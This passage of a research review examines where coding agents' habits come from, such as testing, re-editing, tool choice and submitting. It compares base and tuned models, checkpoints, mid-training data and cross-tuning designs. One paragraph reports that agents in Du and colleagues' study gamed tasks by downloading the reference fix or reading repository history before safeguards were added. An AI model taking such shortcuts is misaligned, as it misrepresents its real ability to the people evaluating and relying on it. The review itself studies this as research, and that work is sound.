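| Made a valid re-edit after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Explicitly submitted | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
| Left an empty patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |
| Changed exactly the same files as the reference fix | 44.92 | 61.05 | 57.42 | 72.09 |

Both base models already run tests in most runs, so post-training wasn't needed to create that behaviour. They re-edit after a failure much less often, and the post-trained models do this about twice as often as the base models. Qin and colleagues conclude that base models already have several parts of the agent workflow, and that post-trained models carry them out more consistently.

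Percentage points can mislead when one rate is already high. Qwen's testing rate could rise by at most 14 points, while its re-editing rate could rise by 68. Odds avoid this ceiling:

odds = rate ÷ (1 − rate)

After post-training, the odds that Qwen runs tests rise fivefold, from 6.1 to 30, and the odds that it re-edits rise less than fourfold, from 0.47 to 1.76. In percentage points, however, re-editing changes three times as much as testing. A report should give the original rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

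"Ran tests" also includes tests that don't check a fix. MiMo's base model ran tests in 76.80% of runs but made a valid source edit in only 62.12%, so at least 14.7% of its runs included a test and no valid edit. Some of those tests may have been attempts to understand the bug.

The main problem with the comparison is that the base models ran in ASAP and the post-trained models ran in the original SWE-agent scaffold. Qin and colleagues therefore call the comparison "descriptive". The base models had ASAP's borrowed steps, hints and 30-step limit. If the original scaffold allows longer runs, the post-trained models had more chances to recover from a failed test and to submit. If its standing instructions include testing, some of the increase in testing comes from following the prompt.

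The submission rate seems particularly sensitive to the setup. The post-trained Qwen model submitted in 52.17% of these runs. Du and colleagues started their training from the same post-trained model, but used the OpenHands SDK scaffold and other tasks. In their early runs, which include some made after training had begun, 88.3% ended with an explicit finish. The difference from the base model is 32 or 68 percentage points, depending on the figure used.

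### Running both models in both scaffolds

A fairer experiment runs each model in each scaffold on the same tasks. Invented rates for testing could look like this:

| Model | Text-continuation scaffold | Chat scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% | 70% |
| Agent-tuned | 88% | 99% |

The 22-point difference from the start of this section comes from comparing the base model in the continuation scaffold with the tuned model in the chat scaffold. When both models use the same scaffold, tuning strengthens the habit by 11 points in the continuation scaffold and 29 in the chat scaffold, so the size of the effect depends on the scaffold. If the tuned model had tested in only 77% of its continuation runs, the same rate as the base model, tuning would have shown no effect in that scaffold, but the original comparison would still have given a 22-point difference.

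Within each scaffold, both models should get the same borrowed steps, hints, step limit and sampling settings. The experiment should also repeat the runs without borrowed steps, because a tuned model may copy them less than a base model does. Some base models will produce nothing usable in the chat scaffold, and a tuned model may answer the continuation prompt with tool calls in its own format. These unparsable turns should be counted separately. If one of the four combinations of model and scaffold fails almost completely, the experiment can still compare the models in the other scaffold, but it can't show whether the effect of tuning holds in both.

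In full runs, a tuned model may test more often than its base model because it is more inclined to test after an edit, or because it reaches an edit more often. Researchers can separate these causes by sampling both models' next action from the same points in the runs, just after an edit, and comparing how often each model runs a test. Half of these points should come from the base model's runs and half from the tuned model's, since each model may continue its own style of text more easily.

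Measuring many habits at once will also produce some differences by chance. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) estimated how often this happens by splitting repeated runs of the same agent in half and comparing the halves as if they came from different agents. At least one of six workflow measures appeared to differ in 30.53% of the splits, but at least three did so in only 0.78%. Researchers comparing a base model with its tuned version can apply the same check to each model's own runs.

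### One tuning recipe for four base models

Developers post-train their models differently, which makes it hard to compare the effect of tuning across families. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples and ran the results three times on each SWE-bench Verified task:

| Model | Base, pass@1 in ASAP, % | After shared tuning, pass@1 in SWE-agent, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
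| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 37.47 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 24.60 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 19.60 | 12.2 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 18.70 | 11.6 |

The models ranked in the same order before and after tuning, but the bottom two were only 0.26 points apart before and 0.9 after, so the perfect match is partly luck. Qin and colleagues treat the match only as a consistency check. The two weak models gained about four times as much as the two strong ones, perhaps because the examples taught them to handle the format and finish a run. The scaffold also changed, so the gains don't measure the effect of tuning alone. If the tuned models had no borrowed steps, the table understates what they learned.

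These results measure success, not habits. Counting commands in the same runs would tell us more about habits than the earlier comparison of base and post-trained models. If all four tuned models searched and edited alike even though their base versions differed, the shared data would be the likely reason. Any differences that survived tuning would more likely come from the base models.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also allows a direct comparison between two kinds of tuning. In SWE-agent, its developer's version solved 49.40% of the tasks, and the version with the shared tuning solved 37.47%. Both versions should come from the same base, so if the scaffold settings match, differences in their habits would suggest that the tuning caused them.

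### Reinforcement learning on an existing agent

Du and colleagues show how habits can keep changing after a model has become an agent. Their starting model already solved 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands SDK, so the results don't describe the move from base model to agent. The model attempted each of 2,699 coding tasks eight times per pass, for three passes. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 if not. The training signal for attempt i was

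Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward for the task) ÷ (standard deviation of those rewards + a tiny constant)

Training makes the text of an attempt more probable when A is positive and less probable when it is negative. Nothing in the reward mentions how the model should work. Du and colleagues then compared 420 runs from the start of training with 420 from the end:

| Behaviour | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
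| Rereads a file it edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Files examined before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Ends with an explicit finish | 88.3% | 91.9% |
| Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Malformed tool calls, as a share of all calls | 1.07% | 0.15% |

Du and colleagues conclude that training changed self-checking more than recovery from errors. Some of the increase may simply reflect longer runs, because the average number of turns rose from 46.6 to 83.1. If the chance of rereading an edited file were the same at every turn, the extra turns alone would raise the share of runs with at least one reread to

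1 − (1 − 0.736)^(83.1 ÷ 46.6) ≈ 91%

The same calculation for the test suite gives about 97%, above the 93.6% observed. These figures are rough because real runs vary in length and the chance isn't constant. But whether a run did something at least once is a poor measure when run length changes, and a rate per edit would be better. The number of files examined before the first edit is more reliable evidence of a new workflow, because turns added after that edit can't affect it.

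The model's preferred tool depended on the scaffold. In OpenHands SDK, reading files through the shell fell from 20.1% to 9.7% of calls, while the scaffold's own `view` command rose from 14.5% to 24.6%. A separate training run from the same starting model, in Claude Code, moved slightly the other way, with structured file tools falling from 37.8% to 32.0% of calls and shell reading rising from 6.5% to 7.3%. The comparison is approximate because the scaffolds offer different tools and each had only one training run. Even so, neither run justifies concluding that reinforcement learning generally favours the shell or dedicated tools.

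A habit can also disappear from the counts because training has gone wrong. In a failed training run with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average number of turns fell from 18.9 to about 1. The model had stopped making valid tool calls, but in a typical late run it still wrote the shell commands in its prose, where a parser would miss them.

Du and colleagues also found that agents took shortcuts before safeguards were added. The agents downloaded the reference fix at a rate of 1.9% and read the repository's history at a rate of 4.6% to 20.5%, depending on the setup. In ASAP, the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base model seemed to look for a reference solution online in only one of 4,000 runs. Tuning might have created this habit, but the tasks, scaffolds and network access may all have differed between the studies. Running the base model and the agent in one environment with the same network access would be a much better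 test.

### From a base model to regular use of Python

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) uses a method called ZeroTIR to train Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics problems, with no examples of tool use. When the model writes a block of Python, the scaffold runs the code and inserts the result. The reward depends on the final answer. After training, 89% of the 7B model's answers used code.

The base model already wrote some code before agent training, so training strengthened an existing habit. During training, the share of answers with code fell at first and then rose, and it could not have fallen from zero. The comparison table lists a code rate of 0.0 for Qwen2.5 7B, but that figure is for the instruction-tuned model, not the base. Without a measured starting rate, the size of the increase is unclear.

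The 7B models used code more when they had the tool during training. One that trained without it, but could make up to four calls in testing, scored 0.143 on the paper's measure of code use, compared with 1.71 to 3.69 for those that trained with it. More than 90% of the trained models' correct answers with code ran it only once, even when the limit was higher. The paper suggests that early attempts at several calls earned poor rewards because the code was bad, which pushed the models towards a single useful call.

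### Random rewards and code without execution

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, wrote Python in its answers before and after reinforcement learning. The model could not run the code, so this was a style of reasoning and not tool use. Python appeared in 65% of answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards. The rate rose even when the rewards were random or went only to wrong answers. Random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers.

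Random rewards can't tell a model that code is useful, so the increase must come from how training acts on an existing tendency. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. The objective for each token is

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where r is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, a token at 10% gets no further upward push once it passes 12%. A token at 90% would have to pass 108%, so nothing ever cuts off its upward push, although its downward push stops below 72%. Random rewards push equally often in both directions, and clipping then tilts the balance towards whatever the model already does most.

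Other researchers dispute the cause of the accuracy gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them mainly to test problems in Qwen's training data, and reports that only correct rewards helped consistently on an uncontaminated benchmark. According to a later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. The review lists that paper's argument that the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains, but considers the question open.

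The starting measurement is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what the untrained model achieves with ordinary prompting. Shao and colleagues' post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4% without any training. The same prompt might also change how often the model writes code, and the 65% was measured under only one prompt. Contamination is a smaller problem for the code count than for the accuracy gains, because having seen a problem before doesn't explain why the model would write more Python.

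Training can also weaken the habit of writing code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewarding correct answers reduced code use in Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, while random and format rewards did not significantly reduce it. An instruction-tuned Llama model almost never wrote code before or after training. ZeroTIR also trained a general Qwen2.5 base model of this size with rewards for correct answers, but code eventually became much more common. One difference is that only ZeroTIR ran the code. Rewards for correct answers may favour Python when it returns a result and plain language when it doesn't. Training the same base model with and without code execution, using the same prompt, would test this.

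### Commands change between releases

The choice of tuned model also affects the result, because developers keep changing their agents. Badertdinov and Golubev classified commands in 143,209 coding runs and compared recent models on a fixed set of 110 tasks. Two of their measures are the share of file reads that use `sed -n`, which prints chosen lines, and the share of test commands that use `pytest -q`, which shortens the output. All of these Claude models ran at the high reasoning setting:

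| Model and scaffold | `sed -n`, % of reads | `pytest -q`, % of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, generic | 6.9 | 22.7 |
| Opus 4.7, generic | 58.8 | 71.7 |
| Opus 4.8, generic | 61.0 | 96.2 |
| Opus 5, generic | 57.7 | 99.8 |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 2.8 | 97.7 |

Almost all of the change in `sed -n` use happened between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Comparing the base version of such a model with Opus 4.6 alone might suggest that tuning leaves `sed -n` rare, while comparing it with 4.7 could suggest that tuning makes it common. Anthropic hasn't released base versions of these models, so outsiders can't tell whether the jump came from new pretraining or new post-training. Finding out would require checkpoints saved between those two stages.

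Claude Code has its own tool for reading files, which probably explains why `sed -n` nearly disappears there. The preference for `pytest -q` carries over. A habit seen in both scaffolds is better suited to comparison with a base model than one that appears only when a tool is missing.

The reasoning setting needs to match as well. When Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, moving from the lowest to the highest setting raised the number of actions from 31.3 to 54.4. The share of runs in which the model reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The share of reads that used `sed -n` changed little, from 3.6% to 2.4%.

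## Tracing a habit to pretraining, mid-training or tuning data

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show that a habit changed during tuning, but it can't show why, even when both models run in the same scaffold with the same settings. Suppose a model runs the tests before its first edit in 40% of runs before tuning and 60% afterwards. The increase may come from tuning data in which many runs begin with a test. But the model has also trained for longer, perhaps on longer texts, and either could have made it better at running tests. The comparison also doesn't show whether the choice of base model mattered, because another base model might have reached 60% on the same data or stayed at 40%.

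To identify a habit's source, an experimenter has to change one part of training and hold the rest fixed. Several published experiments come close, but most compare benchmark scores, so they are more useful as experimental designs than as evidence about habits.

### Successive checkpoints of one model

Comparing checkpoints saved during one training run narrows down when a change happened. Qin and colleagues tested nine checkpoints from their internal 30B model, running each one eight times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They matched the borrowed steps between checkpoints, so differences in the prefix can't explain the results.

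| End of stage | What changed in training | Context length, tokens | Pass@1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lower learning rate, better data, instructions added | 8K | 10.15 |
| 3 | Agent trajectories added, longer texts | 32K | 27.30 |
| 4 | Longer texts | 128K | 29.95 |
| 5 | Longer texts | 256K | 30.65 |

The share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% at the end of stage 1 to 97.06% at the end of stage 2. Instruction data is a plausible cause because it trains models to keep to a format. However, the learning rate and the quality of the other data also changed in stage 2, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three changes.

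Success rose most in stage 3, which introduced the first trajectories. The share of runs that produced an applicable patch rose from 36.33% to 63.88%, and the share in which the model ran tests also rose, to 65.64%. Some of the gain could come from a change in working style, but the patches also improved. The share of applicable patches that solved the task rose from about 28% at the end of stage 2 to about 43% at the end of stage 3. If only the number of applicable patches had changed, pass@1 would have reached about 18% instead of 27%.

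In stage 3, 63.88% of runs had an applicable patch, but the model made what Qin and colleagues call an autonomous source edit in only 42.86%. One likely explanation is that many of the other patches followed ASAP's hint to edit a source file.

The context length also rose from 8K to 32K tokens in stage 3, so the trajectories may not have caused the jump. Qin and colleagues ran the stage 2 model beyond its trained length using YaRN, which adapts how a model handles word positions to longer texts. A model that handles long texts poorly would do worst late in a run, when it should be editing and testing. Training on longer contexts could therefore increase testing even if the trajectories had no effect on the model's preferences.

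Four short training branches from the end of stage 2, with and without trajectories at 8K and at 32K, would separate the effect of the trajectories from that of the longer context. A check that needs no new training would compare the stage 2 and stage 3 models in the existing runs, using only turns where the whole text still fits within 8K tokens. The outputs in the three borrowed steps total at most 9,000 characters, so many runs should have room within that limit for some of the model's own turns. If the stage 3 model chose different actions from the stage 2 model on those turns, longer context would be a less likely explanation.

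Comparing checkpoints within a stage is more controlled because the type of data and the context length stay the same. In the last third of stage 1, pass@1 rose by 2.23 points, while the average of conventional benchmarks rose by 0.25. Training at that point included no deliberately added instruction or trajectory data, so ordinary pretraining was still improving the model as an agent. Some of the later differences are too small to interpret. If runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, each pass@1 score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even with the same tasks throughout, the 0.70-point gain in stage 5 could be chance.

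### Adding data in mid-training

A stronger design starts with several copies of one checkpoint, trains each on different data for the same number of tokens, and then tunes them all the same way. Jiang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained one copy on their MidTool-Mix, which contains 20.3 billion tokens of web pages, PDFs, code and synthetic tool-use records, and a control copy on about 20 billion tokens from Dolmino, the general mid-training mixture of Olmo 3. They then tuned each copy on the same 100,000 tool-use examples.

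The three benchmarks below cover function calls (BFCL), simulated customer service (τ²-Bench) and tasks on real tool servers (MCP-Universe):

| Mid-training data | BFCL, % | τ²-Bench pass@1, % | MCP-Universe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.73 | 8.54 | 13.20 |
| Dolmino | 43.10 | 7.37 | 5.41 |
| MidTool's web pages, PDFs and code only | 42.30 | 7.30 | 12.20 |
| The same, plus records built from tool definitions | 47.59 | 4.23 | 6.80 |
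| The same, plus records built from documents | 44.66 | 8.99 | 8.46 |
| Complete MidTool-Mix | 50.25 | 12.23 | 18.66 |

MidTool-Mix raised the BFCL score by 10.5 points, but the Dolmino control raised it by 3.4, which leaves about 7 points attributable to the difference in content. Without the control, the whole gain would seem to come from MidTool-Mix's tool-use content.

The MCP-Universe column shows that the effects of separate data sources can't simply be added. Adding one kind of record to the web pages, PDFs and code lowered the score by 5.40 points, and adding only the other kind lowered it by 3.74. If the effects added up, the complete mixture would score about 3, but it scored 18.66. A habit could also depend on a combination of sources, so removing one source and finding no change wouldn't prove that the source was irrelevant.

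These are scores, not habits. The closest measure to a habit is BFCL's hallucination score, which covers whether a model recognises when no listed tool fits the request. Higher is better:

| Tuning | 4B: no mid-training, % | 4B: MidTool-Mix, % | 8B: no mid-training, % | 8B: MidTool-Mix, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 60.46 | 56.95 | 65.03 | 59.82 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 55.19 | 60.10 | 52.79 | 64.22 |

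After supervised tuning alone, the models mid-trained on MidTool-Mix did worse by 3.5 and 5.2 points. After reinforcement learning, they did better by 4.9 and 11.4 points. Whether this mid-training data increases over-calling therefore depends on the tuning that follows. Ruling out chance would require repeated training runs, but the pattern is the same at both model sizes.

A small pilot with Gemma-3-4B comes closer to measuring behaviour. Jiang and colleagues trained the model on MidTool-Mix, which is text only, then gave it and a comparison model the same tuning on images and text-based tool use. On tasks that required image tools, the MidTool-Mix model called tools more often, and 72.3% of its calls succeeded, compared with 58.6% for the other model. The higher frequency suggests that mid-training on text changed the model's readiness to use tools of an unfamiliar kind. Better calling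 skill could also contribute, since a model may be more likely to keep calling tools when its calls work.

In their reinforcement learning runs, the versions with and without MidTool-Mix earned increasingly similar rewards in the training environment but still performed differently on the three benchmarks. A probe that used only tasks like those in training could therefore miss an influence of mid-training that affects performance on other tasks.

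#### Written procedures and recorded runs

Sun, Li and Cheng (2026), in *SPT*, varied the base model and the tuning data as well as the mid-training data. Their new data source was SkillCorpus, a collection of 38,040 published "skills", which are reusable instructions for agents. Unlike a trajectory, which records what an agent did on one occasion, a skill explains how to do a type of task. Either could give a model a workflow habit, for example if many skills include the instruction to run the tests first.

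The three base models had completed only general pretraining, which makes them good starting points for tracing a habit. Sun and colleagues compared no mid-training with mid-training on Dolmino, on the AgentBank collection of trajectories, and on SkillCorpus, using 348 million tokens for each. They then tuned every version on either xLAM-FC, a set of function calls, or Tulu 3, a general instruction set. The table gives the average of four tool-use benchmarks over five training seeds. (A seed is a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data.)

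| Base and tuning data | No mid-training | Dolmino | AgentBank | SkillCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeCo 1.6B, xLAM-FC | 13.85 | 18.20 | 20.62 | 25.40 |
| MeCo 1.6B, Tulu 3 | 12.94 | 15.56 | 17.98 | 22.06 |
| Instella 3B, xLAM-FC | 21.44 | 25.78 | 28.52 | 38.43 |
| Instella 3B, Tulu 3 | 20.52 | 24.16 | 26.03 | 33.80 |
| Olmo 3 7B, xLAM-FC | 28.50 | 33.33 | 44.05 | 53.46 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Tulu 3 | 26.49 | 30.41 | 41.03 | 45.82 |

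SkillCorpus came first in all six rows. The two collections also cover different subjects, so this doesn't show that written procedures generally teach more than recorded runs. Simulated household tasks and similar material make up 44% of AgentBank's tokens, while code, shell and database tasks make up 11%. Software is the largest category in SkillCorpus, at 36% of packages.

The order of the data also mattered. The 1.6B model scored 22.06 after Tulu 3 tuning when each supporting file was next to the instruction that mentions it, and 16.09 when the same files were in random order. So even if an experimenter traces a habit to a set of documents, a model trained on them in another order may not acquire it.

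None of this establishes that habits changed. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, their averages don't separate failures in choosing a tool, filling in arguments and recovering from errors. A study of habits would run the tuned models in a scaffold and compare, for example, how often models trained on skills and models trained on trajectories run a test before editing.

#### A workflow written into the training data

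*Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a model with just under 2 billion parameters, pretrained from scratch on about 11 trillion tokens, 200 billion of them from trajectories. The trajectory data has 70 billion tokens for code, 60 billion for deep research and 20 billion for mathematics. The rest includes tool calls, planning and restructured reasoning.

The developers made the restructured reasoning data by using language models to rewrite existing reasoning into five tagged parts in a fixed order: analysis, plan, action, reflection and summary. If the base model tends to work through these parts in this order when neither the task nor the prefix suggests them, the trajectory data is a likely source, because few human documents follow that pattern. A tendency to plan before acting would be much weaker evidence, because ordinary text also contains many plans.

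*Youtu-LLM* makes claims about performance. It reports that the restructured reasoning improved scores on agent benchmarks and that the finished model outperforms others of its size. A comparison with other developers' models can't isolate the effect of the trajectories, because Youtu-LLM also differs from those models in its tokenizer, general data and training schedule. To trace a habit to them, the developers would have to train another copy of Youtu-LLM with ordinary text in place of the trajectories.

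### Planting one tool in the training text

Mid-training mixtures contain so many kinds of data that it is hard to tell which part caused a change. An experimenter can instead add one specific thing to the training data and check whether the model's choices move towards it. *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a choice between five online tools that all identify the language of a text.

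Blankenstein and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write articles about one of the five tools, Text Language by API-Ninjas. The articles included blog notes, how-to guides and troubleshooting lists, and repeated the tool's name and description throughout. The researchers then continued training a model on this corpus of about 3.5 million tokens, stopping at three points to measure how often the model chose the tool. At each point, the model answered each of 100 requests five times, with the list rotated so that each tool appeared first once.

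| Training on the planted text | Share choosing the tool | Approximate number of runs, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 3 |
| One third of the corpus | 12.2% | 61 |
| Two thirds | 12.2% | 61 |
| Whole corpus | 12.8% | 64 |

The tool's share rose more than twentyfold, but even at the end it was below the 20% it would get if the model chose evenly among the five tools. Nearly all of the increase came in the first third of training, and the three extra choices at the end could easily be due to chance. The learning rate was falling during this time, which may help explain why the share levelled off.

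The main text calls the model in this experiment Qwen3-8B, which is the name of the post-trained version. The appendix on the training setup instead names Qwen3-8B-Base, loaded in a compressed 4-bit form, and labels the starting point "base". The appendix is more specific, so the result probably describes a base model, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to confirm this from the code.

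Blankenstein and colleagues don't describe a control model trained on other text, so any further training might have caused some of the shift. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the share rose this much for exactly the tool they planted. A good control would be a second copy of the model, trained on the same articles rewritten to describe one of the other four tools. If each copy moved towards its own tool, neither extra training nor the style of the articles could explain the difference.

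Exposure in training is also only one influence on the choice. The total variation distance measures how far a set of choices has moved:

TV(p, q) = ½ × (sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all tools i)

The distance between two sets of tool shares is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The planted text moved the choices by at least 0.12, since one tool's share rose by that much. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Blankenstein and colleagues swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in the prompt, which moved the choices by 0.34 on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and the range of tools differ, but a probe for planted preferences has to keep the descriptions in the prompt fixed.

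The same method would work for terminal commands. One copy of a base model could be trained on tutorials that search with `grep`, and another on the same tutorials with equivalent `rg` commands. If the copies then searched differently in a scaffold, the tutorials would be the cause. This would show that tutorials can create a preference, but not that they created one in a released model, because a real corpus rarely concentrates so heavily on one tool. Repeating the experiment with the tutorials diluted to 10% and 1% of the training text would show how much exposure is needed to create the preference.

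### Swapping tuning data between two base models

Planting tests a source the experimenter already suspects. Cross-tuning is broader and tests whether a behaviour depends more on the base model or on its tuning data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used it in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to find the origin of cognitive biases in language models, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

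The study measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to paired prompts. For anchoring, for example, the model chose what share of a budget to allocate, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that began with a question about whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias and a negative score means the opposite of the expected bias.

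Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because tuning had changed some of their biases in opposite directions:

| Bias | OLMo-7B: base | OLMo-7B: tuned | T5-11B: base | T5-11B: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

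Both base models scored close to zero on valid arguments, while the tuned models' scores were far apart. This before-and-after comparison doesn't establish that the two tuning datasets created opposite biases, because the models also came from different bases, and the same data might have affected each base differently.

Itzhak and colleagues therefore tuned each base model on its original dataset and on the other model's dataset. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing twelve tuned models, to measure how much the scores vary by chance. The biases varied somewhat between seeds, slightly more than measures such as factual knowledge, but not enough to hide the overall pattern.

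To compare the patterns, they treated each model's bias scores as a vector, or list of numbers, and grouped the models by base model, by tuning dataset, and with an algorithm that was given neither label. If tuning data is the main influence, models that share a dataset should have similar vectors. If pretraining matters more, models that share a base should be closer. Grouping by base gave the clearest clusters. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that others had tuned on the same two datasets supported this result.

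A base model can therefore influence a tuned model's behaviour even if it barely shows that behaviour itself. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a "latent bias" which tuning then brings out. Cross-tuning shows that the base models responded differently to the same data, but it doesn't measure this bias directly, and OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text. The main experiment also used LoRA, which trains a limited set of added weights and might have preserved more of each base model's original behaviour. The Llama and Mistral versions had full tuning, so LoRA can't account for all of the evidence.

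### Cross-tuning for a tool-use habit

The same design could trace the habit of running the tests before the first edit. An experimenter would tune two base models on each of two sets of agent trajectories and run all four results in the same scaffold on the same tasks. Invented rates could look like this:

| Base model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 55% |
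| B | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **40%** | |

With A₁ as the rate for base A on dataset 1, and so on, three calculations summarise the table:

base effect = ((A₁ + A₂) − (B₁ + B₂)) ÷ 2 = 20 points

data effect = ((A₁ + B₁) − (A₂ + B₂)) ÷ 2 = 10 points

interaction = (A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂) = 0 points

Choosing base A instead of B raises the rate by 20 points on either dataset, and choosing dataset 1 instead of 2 raises it by 10 points on either base, so the base has the larger effect. Grouping the models as Itzhak and colleagues do would lead to the same conclusion, since models with the same base are 10 points apart and models with the same data are 20 points apart. The comparison could also cover search commands, edits and stopping if each model had a list of habit rates instead of one.

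An interaction means that the effect of the data depends on the base. Suppose base B had a rate of 30% on both datasets. Dataset 1 would then raise the rate by 10 points for A and not at all for B, so the interaction would be 10 points. Perhaps A had learned enough about testing in pretraining to pick up the habit from a few examples, and B had not. The average data effect would be 5 points, which describes neither model. Dividing the habit into a share from pretraining and a share from tuning would then make no sense.

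Detecting an interaction takes more repeats than detecting the other two effects, because it combines the errors of all four rates without averaging them. If rates vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of s, and each combination has n seeds, then

standard error of the base or data effect = s ÷ √n

standard error of the interaction = 2s ÷ √n

With s = 4 points and three seeds, the standard errors are about 2.3 points for the data effect and 4.6 for the interaction. A data effect of 10 points would be fairly clear, but an interaction of 8 could still be chance. Extra runs of the same tuned model don't replace extra seeds, because they don't show how much the result depends on the order of the training data.

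Measuring both base models before tuning, in the same scaffold where possible, would show whether the 20-point gap already exists. It would also help to count how often the trajectories in each dataset run a test before editing. If the two datasets do this equally often, dataset 1 must raise the model's rate in some other way, perhaps through its instructions or the type of task. Tuning on a copy of dataset 1 without the early tests would show whether those steps cause the increase.

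A base effect includes the effects of both pretraining and mid-training. An experimenter can separate the two by starting from one pretrained checkpoint, mid-training it with and without trajectories, and tuning each version on both datasets. The rows of the table then differ only in mid-training.

Work on tool-using models already contains parts of this design. Qin and colleagues tuned four base models on the same data, which fills one column of such a table, and a second dataset would complete it. Sun and colleagues used the full layout, with three bases and two tuning datasets, but they measured scores rather than habits. Without mid-training, the calculation for their smallest and largest models gives a base effect of 14.1 points, a data effect of 1.5 and an interaction of 1.1. With mid-training on SkillCorpus, the interaction rises to 4.3 points because the largest model gains more from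 the function-calling data.

The bases in that comparison have 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, so much of the 14.1-point gap may be due to size. For a habit study, it would be better to compare two bases of similar size with different pretraining text.
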